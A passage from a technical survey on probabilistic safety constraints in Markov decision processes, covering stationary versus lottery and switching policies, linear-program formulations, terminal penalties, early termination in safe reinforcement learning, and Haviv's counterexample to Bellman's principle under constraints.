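Bounded duration is a strong assumption. In a model with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, it means that no run can visit the same working state twice. If a run could return to a state with probability 0.01, it could return twice with probability 0.0001, and so on, so no number of steps would be guaranteed to be enough for the run to finish. A robot that can stand still or turn round violates this assumption. The usual way to satisfy it is to impose a time-out and include the clock in the state, which multiplies the number of states by the length of the time-out.

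Mazumdar and colleagues use the bound to derive the equation $S=QS+K$ for the safety function. They argue that a bound must exist because the working states are transient, but the two-action example contradicts this. The equation doesn't need the bound. We can prove it by looking one step ahead, even for a process that may never stop. Termination affects only whether the equation has other solutions. If there are several, the hitting risk is the smallest non-negative one. For the jammed robot, whose equation is $S=S$, this gives the correct value of 0.

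| Assumption | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| Bounded duration | A joint chance constraint over $\tau_{\max}$ steps is exactly p-safety, and a known factor corrects a discounted bound |
| Certain termination, with finitely many states | The equation for $S$ has one solution, the hitting risk and the probability of success add up to 1, and some stationary policy is optimal under a risk bound |
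| Possible non-termination | The hitting risk is the smallest non-negative solution, and it may add up to less than 1 with the probability of success |

The two local checks, relative safety and barrier certificates, still guarantee p-safety when the process may never stop. The argument for relative safety used $S+T=1$, where $T$ is the probability of reaching the target first, but $S+T\le1$ is enough. The linear program for the best p-safe policy, however, requires that the process is certain to stop.

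### An agent that can wait

Omidi and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without it. The process has one working state, in which the agent can wait or act. Waiting changes nothing. Acting leaves the process in the working state with probability 0.9, takes it to the target with probability 0.08, and to the forbidden state with probability 0.02. The agent could be a robot at a jammed door, where each push may open the door or damage the robot. The agent should maximise the probability of reaching the target while keeping the hitting risk at or below 0.16.

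If a stationary policy acts with probability $\alpha>0$ at every step, its hitting risk is

$$\frac{0.02\,\alpha}{0.1\,\alpha}=0.2.$$

The probability $\alpha$ cancels because the robot keeps pushing until the door opens or it breaks, so acting less often only delays the outcome. The only stationary policy within the limit never acts, and its probability of success is 0.

A lottery policy does far better. With probability 0.8 the agent decides at the start to act at every step, and otherwise it waits forever. The policy's hitting risk is $0.8\times0.2=0.16$ and its probability of success is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$.

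The robot can also do this without the lottery, using almost no randomness. If it pushes up to 15 times and then waits forever, its hitting risk is $0.2\,(1-0.9^{15})\approx0.159$ and it succeeds with probability 0.635. A stationary policy cannot give up in this way, because the robot is in the same state after 15 failed pushes as before the first, and the policy must treat the two situations alike.

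The earlier argument fails here because the occupation measure is infinite for some policies. The lottery policy acts 8 times on average, but its expected number of waits is infinite, so a stationary policy built from the proportions of acts and waits would act with probability zero. The linear program for processes that stop also fails. The waits cancel in its balance equation, which leaves $0.1\,\gamma_{\text{act}}=1$, or exactly ten expected acts, with a risk of 0.2. The program therefore has no solution when the risk limit is 0.16, even though waiting forever is safe.

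In the two-action example, both "fast" and "slow" eventually end the run, so the expected number of times each is used is finite. A stationary policy can therefore match the lottery policy's risk and mean duration. This would also be possible for the robot at the door if waiting had a small chance of ending the run. Suppose someone cancels the task with probability 0.001 at each waiting step. A stationary policy that acts with probability 0.038 then has a hitting risk of 0.16 and succeeds with probability 0.64, just like the lottery policy. Its runs last 208 steps on average. As the chance of cancellation shrinks, the probability of acting needed to match the lottery policy falls towards zero and the runs grow longer without limit. When the chance of cancellation is zero, no stationary policy matches the lottery policy.

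### When stationary policies are enough

Omidi and colleagues prove by example that the gap in success probability between the two kinds of policy can come arbitrarily close to 1. If acting repeatedly ends in failure once in 100 runs and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.0099, a lottery policy succeeds with probability 0.98 and the best stationary policy with probability 0.

However, these examples set the limit just below the risk of always acting. If we raise the limit from 0.0099 to 0.01, always acting becomes permissible and succeeds 99% of the time. In the example with the door, the best probability of success is four times the limit, up to a limit of 0.2. For stationary policies, the best probability stays at 0 until the limit reaches 0.2, then jumps to 0.8. A designer who gets a useless stationary policy could check whether a slightly looser limit would be acceptable.

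The difficulty also depends on having a limit on risk in addition to the objective. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent whose only aim is either to reach a given state or to avoid one. It cites results by Howard and Blackwell from the early 1960s showing that such an agent always has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state over an infinite horizon. This holds whether or not the process is certain to stop. Over a fixed horizon, the best policy can depend heavily on the horizon's length, and generally no policy is best for all lengths.

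Finally, waiting must have zero cost. If every step has at least some fixed positive cost, a policy that may wait forever has an infinite expected cost. A policy with a finite expected cost has a finite mean duration, so its occupation measure is finite and a stationary policy can reproduce that measure. Stationary policies can therefore minimise such a cost as well as any others, provided that some p-safe policy has a finite cost. At the jammed door with a limit of 0.16, no p-safe policy has a finite cost.

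### Success as a long-run average

Chatterjee and colleagues assumed that the process is certain to stop, which let them write the probability of success as an expected total reward. *On reachability of Markov chains* (Ávila and Junca, 2018) drops this assumption and uses a long-run average instead.

They first change the model so that the process never leaves the target once it gets there. The agent then receives a reward of 1 for every step in the target and 0 for every other step. In a successful run the total reward is infinite, but the average reward per step tends to 1. For example, a run that reaches the target after 1,000 steps has an average of 0.9 after 10,000 steps and 0.99 after 100,000. In any other run the average is 0. The expected average is therefore the probability of success:

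$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}_x^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbf{1}_E(X_t)\Big]=\mathbb{P}_x^\pi[\tau_E<\infty].$$

If the process never leaves the forbidden set once it enters, the expected long-run share of time spent there equals the probability of ever entering it. Maximising success under a limit on this risk then becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with average rewards and costs.

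The same idea works when there is no target and the agent only has to stay safe. In *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 for every safe step and make any violation permanent. The highest average reward achievable from a state is then the highest probability of staying safe forever from that state. They consider only deterministic stationary policies, which does not lower this probability because the agent has a single aim.

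An advantage of the average is that it needs no discount factor. In their 2026 paper, Omidi and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum that had to stay close to upright despite random disturbances. They computed the states from which a controller can keep it there forever with probability one, and compared them with those found by a method that discounts. The set computed with discounting included states from which every policy has some chance of failing, and this set grew with stronger discounting.

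### The linear program and the random switch

For the problem with a target and a risk limit, Omidi and colleagues arrive at the same linear program as Ávila and Junca. It has two sets of unknowns. The number $z(x,a)$ is the long-run share of time in which the process is in state $x$ and the agent takes action $a$. The number $\gamma(x,a)$ plays the part of the occupation measure, and counts expected uses before the process settles into its long-run behaviour. In the notation used so far, the program is

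$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{x\in E}\sum_a z(x,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & z(x,a)\ge0,\quad \gamma(x,a)\ge 0 &&\text{for all } x \text{ and } a,\\
& \sum_a z(y,a)=\sum_{x}\sum_a z(x,a)\,P(x,a,y) &&\text{for all } y,\\
& \sum_a z(y,a)+\sum_a\gamma(y,a)=\mu(y)+\sum_{x}\sum_a\gamma(x,a)\,P(x,a,y) &&\text{for all } y,\\
& \sum_{x\in U}\sum_a z(x,a)\le p.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation in $z$ alone requires the long-run shares to stay the same from one step to the next. The equation with both unknowns is the balance equation with an extra term, because a process that arrives in $y$ may now settle there instead of moving on. This term lets the program represent waiting forever.

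At the jammed door, a process that keeps acting can't stay in the working state, so the long-run share of acting there is zero. The remaining equations are

$$z_{\text{wait}}+0.1\,\gamma_{\text{act}}=1,\qquad z_E=0.08\,\gamma_{\text{act}},\qquad z_U=0.02\,\gamma_{\text{act}}.$$

With a limit of 0.16 on $z_U$, the best solution has $\gamma_{\text{act}}=8$, $z_E=0.64$ and $z_{\text{wait}}=0.2$. The agent acts eight times on average, and in one run in five it ends up waiting forever.

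The program's optimal value is correct, but the policy still has to be derived from the solution. Ávila and Junca choose actions in proportion to $z$ in every state where $z$ is positive, and in proportion to $\gamma$ elsewhere. In the working state only $z_{\text{wait}}$ is positive, so their rule gives the policy that never acts. This policy succeeds with probability 0, although the program's optimal value is 0.64.

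Their proof that the rule is optimal relies on a theorem about unconstrained problems. The theorem ensures only that the policy maximises the probability of success minus a penalty weight times the probability of failure, with the weight at its critical value, which is 4 here. Acting leads to success four times as often as to failure, so every policy scores exactly 0, including the useless one.

Omidi and colleagues instead adapt a construction that Krass and Vrieze published in 2002. It uses two stationary policies. The agent begins with an active policy, which takes its proportions from $\gamma$, and at some random moment switches permanently to a resting policy, which takes its proportions from $z$. On each visit to a state $x$ before the switch, the agent switches with probability

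$$\frac{z(x)}{z(x)+\gamma(x)},$$

where $z(x)$ and $\gamma(x)$ are sums over the actions. The agent has to remember only whether it has switched.

At the door, this probability is $0.2/8.2=1/41$, so at each step the robot gives up with probability $1/41$ and otherwise pushes. A push ends the run with probability $\tfrac{40}{41}\times0.1=\tfrac{4}{41}$ per step, four times the probability of giving up. Four in five runs therefore end with a push, and 80% of those succeed, so the probability of success is again 0.64.

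A designer could get the same result by adding an "abandon" action that takes the robot to a harmless state it never leaves. The stationary policy that abandons the task with probability $1/41$ at each step is then optimal. Omidi and colleagues point out that whether a policy is stationary depends on how the states are defined.

### How much stationary policies lose in practice

The door example is an extreme case. Omidi and colleagues also construct a problem with six states, including one target and one forbidden state, and three actions, one of which is to wait. The agent must avoid failure with probability at least 0.85. The switching policy reaches the target with probability 0.537, compared with 0.383 for the stationary policy that Ávila and Junca's rule extracts from the same solution.

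This comparison overstates what stationary policies lose. The extracted policy has a failure probability of 0.043, less than a third of the limit, and Omidi and colleagues don't show that it is the best stationary policy. Their transition probabilities allow a better one. The extracted policy waits forever whenever it reaches the third state. A better one takes the second action there and reduces risk in the second state by choosing the safer of two moves about a quarter of the time.

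| Policy in the six-state problem | Reaches the target | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted stationary policy (the resting policy) | 0.383 | 0.043 |
| Stationary policy that mixes in the second state | 0.497 | 0.150 |
| Switching policy | 0.537 | 0.150 |
| Active policy, used without switching | 0.590 | 0.188 |

The loss from using a stationary policy is therefore at most 0.04 here, rather than 0.15.

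In a larger test, a ship tries to cross a windy river to a port. The ship fails if it hits an island or crosses the river's boundary, and it can anchor permanently in shallow water. If it must stay safe with probability 0.95, the best policy anchors forever in 87% of runs and reaches the port in only 8%. At a safety level of 0.85, it anchors in 45% and reaches the port in 40%. At 0.65, the safety requirement no longer affects the policy, and the ship never anchors permanently. It reaches the port in 67% of runs and fails in the rest.

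Across 12 safety levels, the switching policy was up to 16% more likely to reach the port than the extracted stationary policy. The largest difference was between probabilities of 0.160 and 0.138, and at three levels there was no difference. Here too, a better stationary policy may exist. The results also apply only to a grid model of the river, whose transition probabilities Omidi and colleagues estimated from 100 simulated disturbances for each state and action.

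### Two tasks to complete

Replacing the limit on failure with a second task can make stationary policies sufficient again. In *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, Xuan and Wang (2026) study an agent that should be as likely as possible to complete one task while completing another with at least a given probability. They call the second requirement a "safety constraint". They describe both tasks in co-safe linear temporal logic, a formal language for goals that a finite part of a run can fulfil, such as "visit A and then B". In their test on a small grid, that example is the first task, and the second is to visit C. Traps line the way to B and C, so the two aims conflict.

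Xuan and Wang add the progress on each task to the state and prove that some stationary policy on this larger model is optimal, even though the process may never complete either task. The policy mixes the two aims until the agent completes one task, and then pursues only the other. Unlike the random switch at the jammed door, this switch happens at an event that the enlarged state records.

The proof works because waiting forever completes neither task. If a policy may get stuck in a region from which the agent could still complete one of them, changing the policy so that the agent leaves and tries to complete it can't lower either task's probability of completion. It is therefore enough to consider policies with a finite expected number of visits to each state before the agent completes a task, and a stationary policy can match those numbers.

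With a limit on failure, the same change may break the constraint, because the agent starts taking risks once it stops waiting. No finite part of a run is enough to establish that the robot at the door will never break, so staying safe forever is not the kind of task Xuan and Wang consider. Adding the "abandon" action makes it one, because the robot must then reach either the target or the abandoned state with probability at least 0.84. By their theorem, a stationary policy is enough for this.

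## What happens after a violation

In most of the examples so far, a run ended as soon as it entered the forbidden set. Whether that is the right model depends on the task. A drone that crashes into a wall has no more decisions to make, so its run should end there. A driver who breaks the speed limit may be fined but drives on, so the model should penalize the offence and let the run continue. An overheated motor can cool down and leave the forbidden set, so the model needs actions for the agent to take in the meantime, such as reducing the load. A policy computed for a process that stops at failure doesn't include these actions.

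What happens after a violation doesn't affect the hitting risk of a given policy, which depends only on the path up to the first violation. But it affects the expected cost, and therefore which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot's run can either end at a fall or continue, with someone putting the robot back in the corridor, until it reaches the target. Putting it back may add no cost, or it may take ten steps that cost 1 each.

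| Policy | Hitting risk | Mean cost if a fall ends the run | Mean cost if the return is free | Mean cost if the return takes ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.10 | 2 | 2.22 | 3.33 |
| Always slow | 0.01 | 10 | 10.10 | 10.20 |

### A second occupation measure

The 2023 formulation by Wisniewski and Bujorianu needs a second occupation measure because costs continue after a violation until the process reaches the target.

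Let $\gamma(x,a)$ count the uses of each action up to the first entry into either set, as before, and let $\gamma_E(x,a)$ count them up to the arrival in the target. A stationary policy has to produce both, so in every working state that the process visits before a violation

$$\frac{\gamma(x,a)}{\sum_b\gamma(x,b)}=\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\gamma_E(x,a)}{\sum_b\gamma_E(x,b)}.$$

This condition is not linear, so a second set of balance equations is not enough to keep the problem a linear program.

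If the policy can depend on whether a violation has occurred, we can count the uses before and after the first violation separately. The agent can then choose different proportions in the two phases, and the problem is linear again. When the return is free and the permitted risk is 0.05, this gives the cost of 6.56 found earlier for a policy that remembers a fall. That cost is the sum of the average number of steps before any fall, $58/9$, and the average number after it, $0.05/0.45=1/9$.

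### When failing is the quickest way to finish

If each step carries a penalty and failure ends the run, failing avoids the penalties for the remaining steps. The effect appears when the two-action example gains a third action, "dive", which takes the robot straight into the forbidden state. If the permitted hitting risk is 0.2, always choosing "fast" is well within the bound, with a risk of 0.10 and a mean duration of 2, but it is not optimal.

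"Slow" plays no part in the solution, so the linear program reduces to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \gamma_f+\gamma_d\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \gamma_f,\gamma_d\ge0,\\
& 0.5\,\gamma_f+\gamma_d=1,\\
& 0.05\,\gamma_f+\gamma_d\le0.2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Its solution is $\gamma_f=16/9$ and $\gamma_d=1/9$. The robot dives in one episode in nine, and the mean duration falls to $17/9$, about 1.89.

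| Policy | Mean duration | Hitting risk | Chance of success | Mean steps per successful delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.22 |
| Optimal with dives | 1.89 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.36 |

The robot gives up a tenth of all deliveries to save a ninth of a step. If it decides at the start whether to dive, the remaining runs are no faster than before, so the saving comes entirely from the runs in which it dives.

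The incentive to dive disappears if the run has to continue until the robot delivers the parcel, because a dive then wastes a step. It also disappears when the permitted risk is 0.10 or less, because the robot then needs all of it for fast steps, which save far more time per unit of risk than a dive does. A higher risk limit can therefore lead to worse behaviour than a lower one.

### A terminal penalty or a bound on success

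One remedy is to keep the risk bound and add a penalty of $M$ steps for entering the forbidden state. A dive at the start then counts as $1+M$ steps and always fast as $2+0.1M$, so always fast is better than diving once $M$ exceeds $10/9$. Under the bound of 0.2, always fast is the best policy until $M$ reaches about 88.9. Above that, the best policy is always slow, although the bound would allow more risk.

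In a larger problem, the penalty must be high enough that the agent has no incentive to fail at once in any state. That incentive is strongest where the rest of the task is long and costly, and a penalty large enough for such a state may make the agent too cautious elsewhere. Sometimes the penalty has a natural value, such as the cost of sending another robot.

Requiring a minimum probability of success does not by itself prevent diving. When every run ends in the target or the forbidden set, a success probability of at least 0.8 is equivalent to a hitting risk of at most 0.2, and the optimal policy still dives. Raising the minimum to 0.9 would prevent this, but the designer would have to know in advance that diving stops at 0.9. When a run can go on forever, a minimum success probability also limits how often the agent may wait instead of finishing.

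### Counting the cost of safe runs only

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, from June 2026, leaves the cost of failed runs out of the objective. The paper distinguishes reversible from irreversible violations. If a building reaches 26 °C in summer instead of the intended 23 °C, the violation is reversible and the energy saving is real, so it makes sense to count it. After an irreversible violation such as an aircraft crash, it makes no sense to count the fuel saved as a benefit.

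The formulation gives each trajectory $h$ a weight $w(h)$ between 0 and 1, which the optimiser chooses together with the policy. If $C(h)$ is the total cost and $\beta$ the required probability of safety, the problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[w(h)\,C(h)\big]\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[w(h)\,\mathbf{1}[h\text{ is safe}]\big]\ge\beta.
\end{aligned}
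$$

If every weight is set to 1, the constraint becomes the usual joint chance constraint. An unsafe trajectory contributes nothing to the constraint, so the optimiser sets its weight to 0 whenever the trajectory has a positive cost.

If the weight were fixed at 1 for all safe trajectories, an agent whose run was accumulating a high cost could crash on purpose to remove that cost from the objective. The optimiser must therefore be free to discard high-cost safe trajectories too. Suppose each unit of weighted safety earns a reward $\lambda$. Counting a safe trajectory then adds $C(h)$ to the cost and earns $\lambda$, so the best rule is to count it when $C(h)<\lambda$. The paper's explicit formula uses the threshold $\lambda(1-\beta)$ instead, which would be right only if the weight also multiplied $\beta$ in the constraint.

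In the dive example with $\beta=0.8$, the robot now starts with "fast" every time. It succeeds within three steps with probability 0.7875, and the optimiser makes up the remaining 0.0125 to reach 0.8 by counting two in nine of the successes at the fourth step. A dive contributes nothing, so replacing one of these runs with a dive has no benefit.

After four steps, though, a run no longer counts, and the robot's actions no longer affect the objective. If it dived at that point, the probability of success would be 0.84 instead of 0.90. The paper acknowledges that policies with different levels of safety may all be optimal, but reports no measurable ambiguity in problems with more than a few steps.

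It also proposes a second optimisation to find the safest of them, which maximises the weighted probability of safety while keeping the cost at its minimum. As written, this does not work on the one-step example described earlier, where the free action always fails and the costly one fails half the time. At $\beta=0.25$, always choosing the costly action ties with the coin toss because the weighted probability is 0.25 for both, although the true, unweighted probability of safety is 0.5 for the costly action and 0.25 for the coin toss. Maximising the unweighted probability would select the safer policy.

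### Reduction to a constrained MDP, and results

The weight depends on the whole trajectory, so ordinary dynamic programming does not apply directly. The paper restores the Markov property by making the unsafe state absorbing and adding the running total of the cost to the state. At the end, the agent makes one extra decision, to count the run or discard it. If it counts the run, it incurs the accumulated cost, none of which is charged earlier, and adds 1 towards the constraint if the run was safe. The result is a CMDP, and under continuity and compactness conditions some Markov policy on the enlarged state space is optimal.

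In the experiments, a simulated robot on a 10-by-10 field must reach a target within 15 steps with probability 0.6. The cost is the sum of its commanded speeds. A run fails if the robot enters an unsafe area or does not reach the target in time, so the robot can fail at low cost by staying near the start. The table gives each policy's mean cost over 1,000 simulated runs, in four obstacle layouts.

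| Layout | Standard: failed runs | Standard: successful runs | Standard: all runs | Safe runs only: failed runs | Safe runs only: successful runs | Safe runs only: all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 9.84 | 6.85 | 16.23 | 12.53 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 9.46 | 6.75 | 14.31 | 11.39 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 8.47 | 6.83 | 12.63 | 10.16 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 5.85 | 4.10 | 7.04 | 5.93 |

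Under the standard formulation, failed runs cost less than 1 on average because the robot hardly moves. In successful runs, it takes a long and cautious route. Relaxing the safety requirement only increases the share of runs in which the robot gives up, and does not lower the cost of the successful ones. This is another form of the dive, and it occurs even though the constraint is a lower bound on success.

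When only safe runs count toward the cost, the robot uses its allowed risk to take shortcuts close to the obstacles. The cost of successful runs falls by up to 24%, but the mean cost over all runs rises. The success rates implied by the mean costs vary between about 0.57 and 0.62 because the search for the right penalty was approximate, so small differences like the one in the simple layout mean little.

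The running total makes the computation heavier because it requires cost levels, which a terminal penalty would not need. With a grid of 50 by 50 positions and 225 cost levels, dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each price. Training the paper's neural networks by reinforcement learning took between 91 and 132 minutes per layout. The networks' successful runs had lower costs than those of dynamic programming in the simple layout and higher costs in the other three. In the layout with a slit, the learned policy never found the shortcut.

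### Ending the episode during training

Many learning algorithms end a training episode when the agent breaks a rule. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) generalize this practice in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. They convert a CMDP with a cost budget into an unconstrained MDP that moves to an absorbing end state and gives the agent a final reward $r_e$ once the total cost exceeds the budget. They prove that for a low enough $r_e$, this MDP has the same optimal policy as the CMDP.

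The proof assumes deterministic transitions. A deterministic policy then always produces the same trajectory, and a low enough $r_e$ makes every policy that exceeds the budget worse than every policy that doesn't. The equivalence fails when transitions are random. In the two-action example, $r_e$ acts as a terminal penalty, which, as shown earlier, cannot single out a policy with a hitting risk of 0.05. As $r_e$ falls, the agent minimises the probability of exceeding the budget, which is much stricter than bounding the expected total. On three navigation tasks, Sun and colleagues found that lowering $r_e$ reduced both the cost and the reward, as a penalty would.

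The choice of $r_e$ also determines whether an agent can get a higher return by violating the constraint. In Sun and colleagues' mazes, the agent loses 0.1 per step for up to 32 steps and must not step into lava. An agent that can't find the goal would lose 3.2 by wandering until time runs out, so with $r_e=-1$ it would do better to enter the lava at once. Sun and colleagues used $r_e=-10$.

Early termination can reduce the experience an agent needs, because the agent doesn't have to learn how to behave in states it should never enter. For deterministic problems with finitely many states, Sun and colleagues bound the regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. If 50 of 100 states are forbidden, their worst-case bound is about half as large with early termination. But the agent sees only a small part of the state space in short episodes, so Sun and colleagues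 gave the policy a recurrent network that summarises the last few steps.

This combination succeeded in 10 of 10 trials on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. The best competing method succeeded in 4 of 10 and 2 of 10. Part of the advantage comes from the recurrent network, since the same learning algorithm did worse without it.

For tasks with a positive budget, Sun and colleagues ended the episode at the first cost. In a simulated car task, this gave a higher reward and a lower cost than adding the remaining budget and time to the state. But they note that this method must fail when a ring of costly states surrounds the agent and the budget allows one crossing, because the agent's episodes end at the ring and it never learns what lies outside.

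### Termination with a probability

Legged robots have many constraints, and an untrained robot breaks some of them all the time. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, therefore end the stream of future rewards only with some probability $\theta_t$, which grows with the size of the violation at time $t$. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\gamma\,(1-\theta_k)\Big)r_t\Big].$$

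The simulation itself continues, so the robot can learn to recover. For hard constraints, such as those against knee or base collisions, the maximum of $\theta_t$ is 1. For soft constraints, such as the torque limit on each joint, the maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. At 0.25, a maximal violation lowers the value of all later rewards by a quarter.

The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because the robot could gain by ending negative rewards. *SoloParkour* (2024), which applies the same method to obstacle courses, adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and raises any negative total reward to zero.

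In simulation on flat ground, CaT earned a mean reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A constrained learning method that penalises violations earned 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time. Two variants of CaT, one that ended rewards at every violation and one that treated all constraints as hard, earned no reward. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the robot always broke some constraint at first and so never received a reward to learn from. The first variant was meant to resemble early termination as Sun's group proposed it, but it changed only CaT's termination rule, so its failure is weak evidence against the full method with a recurrent network.

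With CaT, a real four-legged robot crossed obstacles in 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Its success rate was only 42.5% on stairs taken sideways, where it often would not walk. Rewriting the task as a constraint to follow the commanded speed raised overall success to 91%, but also raised the share of time above the torque limit to 1.7%.

Chane-Sane and colleagues aim to bound the probability of a violation at a state and action drawn from the policy's discounted visits. This bounds the discounted share of time spent in violation, which is a CMDP constraint, but not the probability that a run contains a violation. A training episode lasts ten seconds at 50 decisions per second, so a policy that exceeds the torque limit 0.5% of the time does so for an average of 2.5 steps per episode, and could do so in every episode.

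Nor does the training objective enforce the stated bound, since the permitted level appears nowhere in it. A simple case makes clear what it does instead. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching the target, there is no discounting, and every unsafe step has the same termination probability $\theta$. If $M$ is the number of unsafe steps before the target, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi\big[(1-\theta)^M\,\mathbf{1}[\tau_E<\infty]\big].$$

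With $\theta=1$, only runs without a violation count, so the agent maximises the probability of reaching the target before the forbidden set. With a small $\theta$, a successful run loses about $\theta$ for each unsafe step, which amounts to a penalty on the expected number of unsafe steps. To meet a given limit on risk, a designer has to adjust $\theta$ and measure the risk of the resulting policy.

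## Risk judged at the start and risk judged along the way

P-safety, expected-cost bounds and chance constraints usually apply only from the initial state. They limit an average over all possible runs, so a policy can satisfy them and still take large risks once it reaches a particular state. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which is that after any step of an optimal policy, the remaining decisions are optimal for the state the process has reached. This principle can fail when a constraint is imposed only at the start.

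### Haviv's example

*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) reproduces a counterexample from Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). From state $x$, the process moves with equal probability to state $y$ or into chain 1, a group of states it never leaves. In chain 1 it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. In $y$, the agent chooses between chain 2, which pays \$10 per step, and chain 3, which pays \$20 per step but where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

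Choosing chain 3 gives $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.1=0.15$, which exceeds the limit, so the agent must choose chain 2. But an agent that starts in $y$ would choose chain 3, because 0.1 is within the limit. The optimal policy from $x$ is therefore not optimal from $y$.

Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal from $y$, but for a stricter limit. Suppose the process is in $y$ at a given time with probability $q$, and let $\bar R$ be the average risk in all other runs. The limit that remains for $y$ is

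$$p_y=\frac{p-(1-q)\bar R}{q}.$$

In Haviv's example this is $(0.125-0.5\times0.2)/0.5=0.05$.

They concede that this may not satisfy everyone. An agent in $y$ knows that it will never enter chain 1, yet chain 1 determines what it may do. This violates time consistency, which Shapiro defines as requiring that optimal decisions never depend on scenarios already known to be impossible. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the agent can control.

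The remaining limit can also be too loose. Suppose the permitted risk is 0.05, the agent reaches a certain state in 5% of runs, and all other runs are free of risk. The formula then gives a limit of 1 for that state, so the agent is allowed to fail every time it gets there.

### A policy that is reckless in one state

Mazumdar and colleagues cite Haviv's result as their reason for using a linear program instead of dynamic programming. They test their learning algorithm on a problem with five states. State 4 is forbidden, state 5 is the target, and the hitting risk from state 1 must not exceed 0.5.

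| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 (0.9) or 3 (0.1) |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 (0.1) or 3 (0.9) |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Forbidden (0.8) or target (0.2) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 (0.2) or target (0.8) |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Forbidden (0.8) or target (0.2) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Target (1) |

We can solve it by comparing how much reward each choice adds per unit of risk. In state 3, action 1 gives 3 more reward than action 2 and adds 0.8 to the risk, or 3.75 per unit. If the agent takes action 1 there, state 3 is worth 4 with a risk of 0.8. Action 2 in state 2 is then worth $1+0.2\times4=1.8$, with a risk of $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. Switching to action 1 in state 2 would add only 0.2 in reward for 0.64 in risk, or 0.31 per unit. Steering from state 1 towards state 3 instead of state 2 adds $2.2/0.64$, or 3.44 per unit.

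The agent should therefore always take action 1 in state 3, never take it in state 2, and use the rest of the permitted risk to steer towards state 3. If $m$ is the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2, the risk from state 1 is

$$0.16\,m+0.8\,(1-m)\le0.5,$$

which requires $m\ge0.46875$. The reward is highest when $m$ is as small as possible:

$$1+0.46875\times1.8+0.53125\times4=3.96875.$$

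The probability $u$ of action 1 in state 1 satisfies $m=0.1+0.8u$, so $u\approx0.461$. Mazumdar and colleagues report the same policy and value.

The risk is exactly 0.5 from state 1 but 0.8 from state 3, which the process visits in 62.5% of runs. The formula for the remaining limit also gives 0.8, since $(0.5-0.46875\times0.16)/0.53125=0.8$. An operator who first looked at the system in state 3 would conclude that the policy breaks the rule.

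### The same bound in every working state

The most direct remedy is to require a risk of at most 0.5 from every working state. In state 3, the agent can then take action 1 with probability at most $0.5/0.8=0.625$, which makes the state worth $1+3\times0.625=2.875$.

In state 2, action 2 is now worth $1+0.2\times2.875=1.575$ and has a risk of $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. Action 1 is worth 2 and has a risk of 0.8. If $b$ is the probability of choosing action 1, the bound requires $0.1+0.7b\le0.5$, so $b$ can be at most $4/7$. At that maximum, state 2 is worth about 1.818.

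The bound in state 1 now holds automatically, because the risk there is an average of the risks in states 2 and 3. The agent always takes action 2, which usually leads to the more valuable state 3, and earns

$$1+0.1\times1.818+0.9\times2.875\approx3.769.$$

This is only 5% less than before. The risk from state 1 is still 0.5, but the agent can no longer concentrate it in the state where it earns the most.

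In some problems, no policy can meet the stricter requirement. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) defines the maximal probabilistic safe set as the states from which some policy keeps the risk within a given tolerance. If the process may enter a working state outside this set, no policy can keep the risk within the tolerance in every state. Suppose one run in ten reaches a state with an unavoidable risk of 0.3. That state adds only 0.03 to the overall risk, but it makes a tolerance of 0.05 in every state impossible to meet.

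Even when a suitable policy exists, there may be none that is best from every starting state. Suppose the bound is 0.5. In state $y$, an agent can take a risky action, which earns 1 and fails with probability 0.5, or a safe action, which earns nothing. Both actions end the run. In an earlier state $x$, the agent can take a bold action, which earns 10 and fails with probability 0.5 but otherwise leads to $y$, or a cautious action, which earns nothing and always leads to $y$.

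No stationary policy is best from both $x$ and $y$. From $y$, the best policy takes the risky action. From $x$, the best policy takes the bold action and then the safe action in $y$, with a reward of 10 and a risk of 0.5. If the policy took the risky action in $y$, being bold in $x$ would raise the risk to 0.75, so the agent would have to be cautious in $x$ and would earn only 1.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu minimise the expected cost subject to $S_\pi\le p$ and state that their Theorem 1 rules out a duality gap, a difference in optimal value between penalising risk in the objective and bounding it with a constraint. When the bound applies to a single starting distribution, this result follows from the linear program. The result does not imply that one policy is best from every start, as the example with $x$ and $y$ shows.

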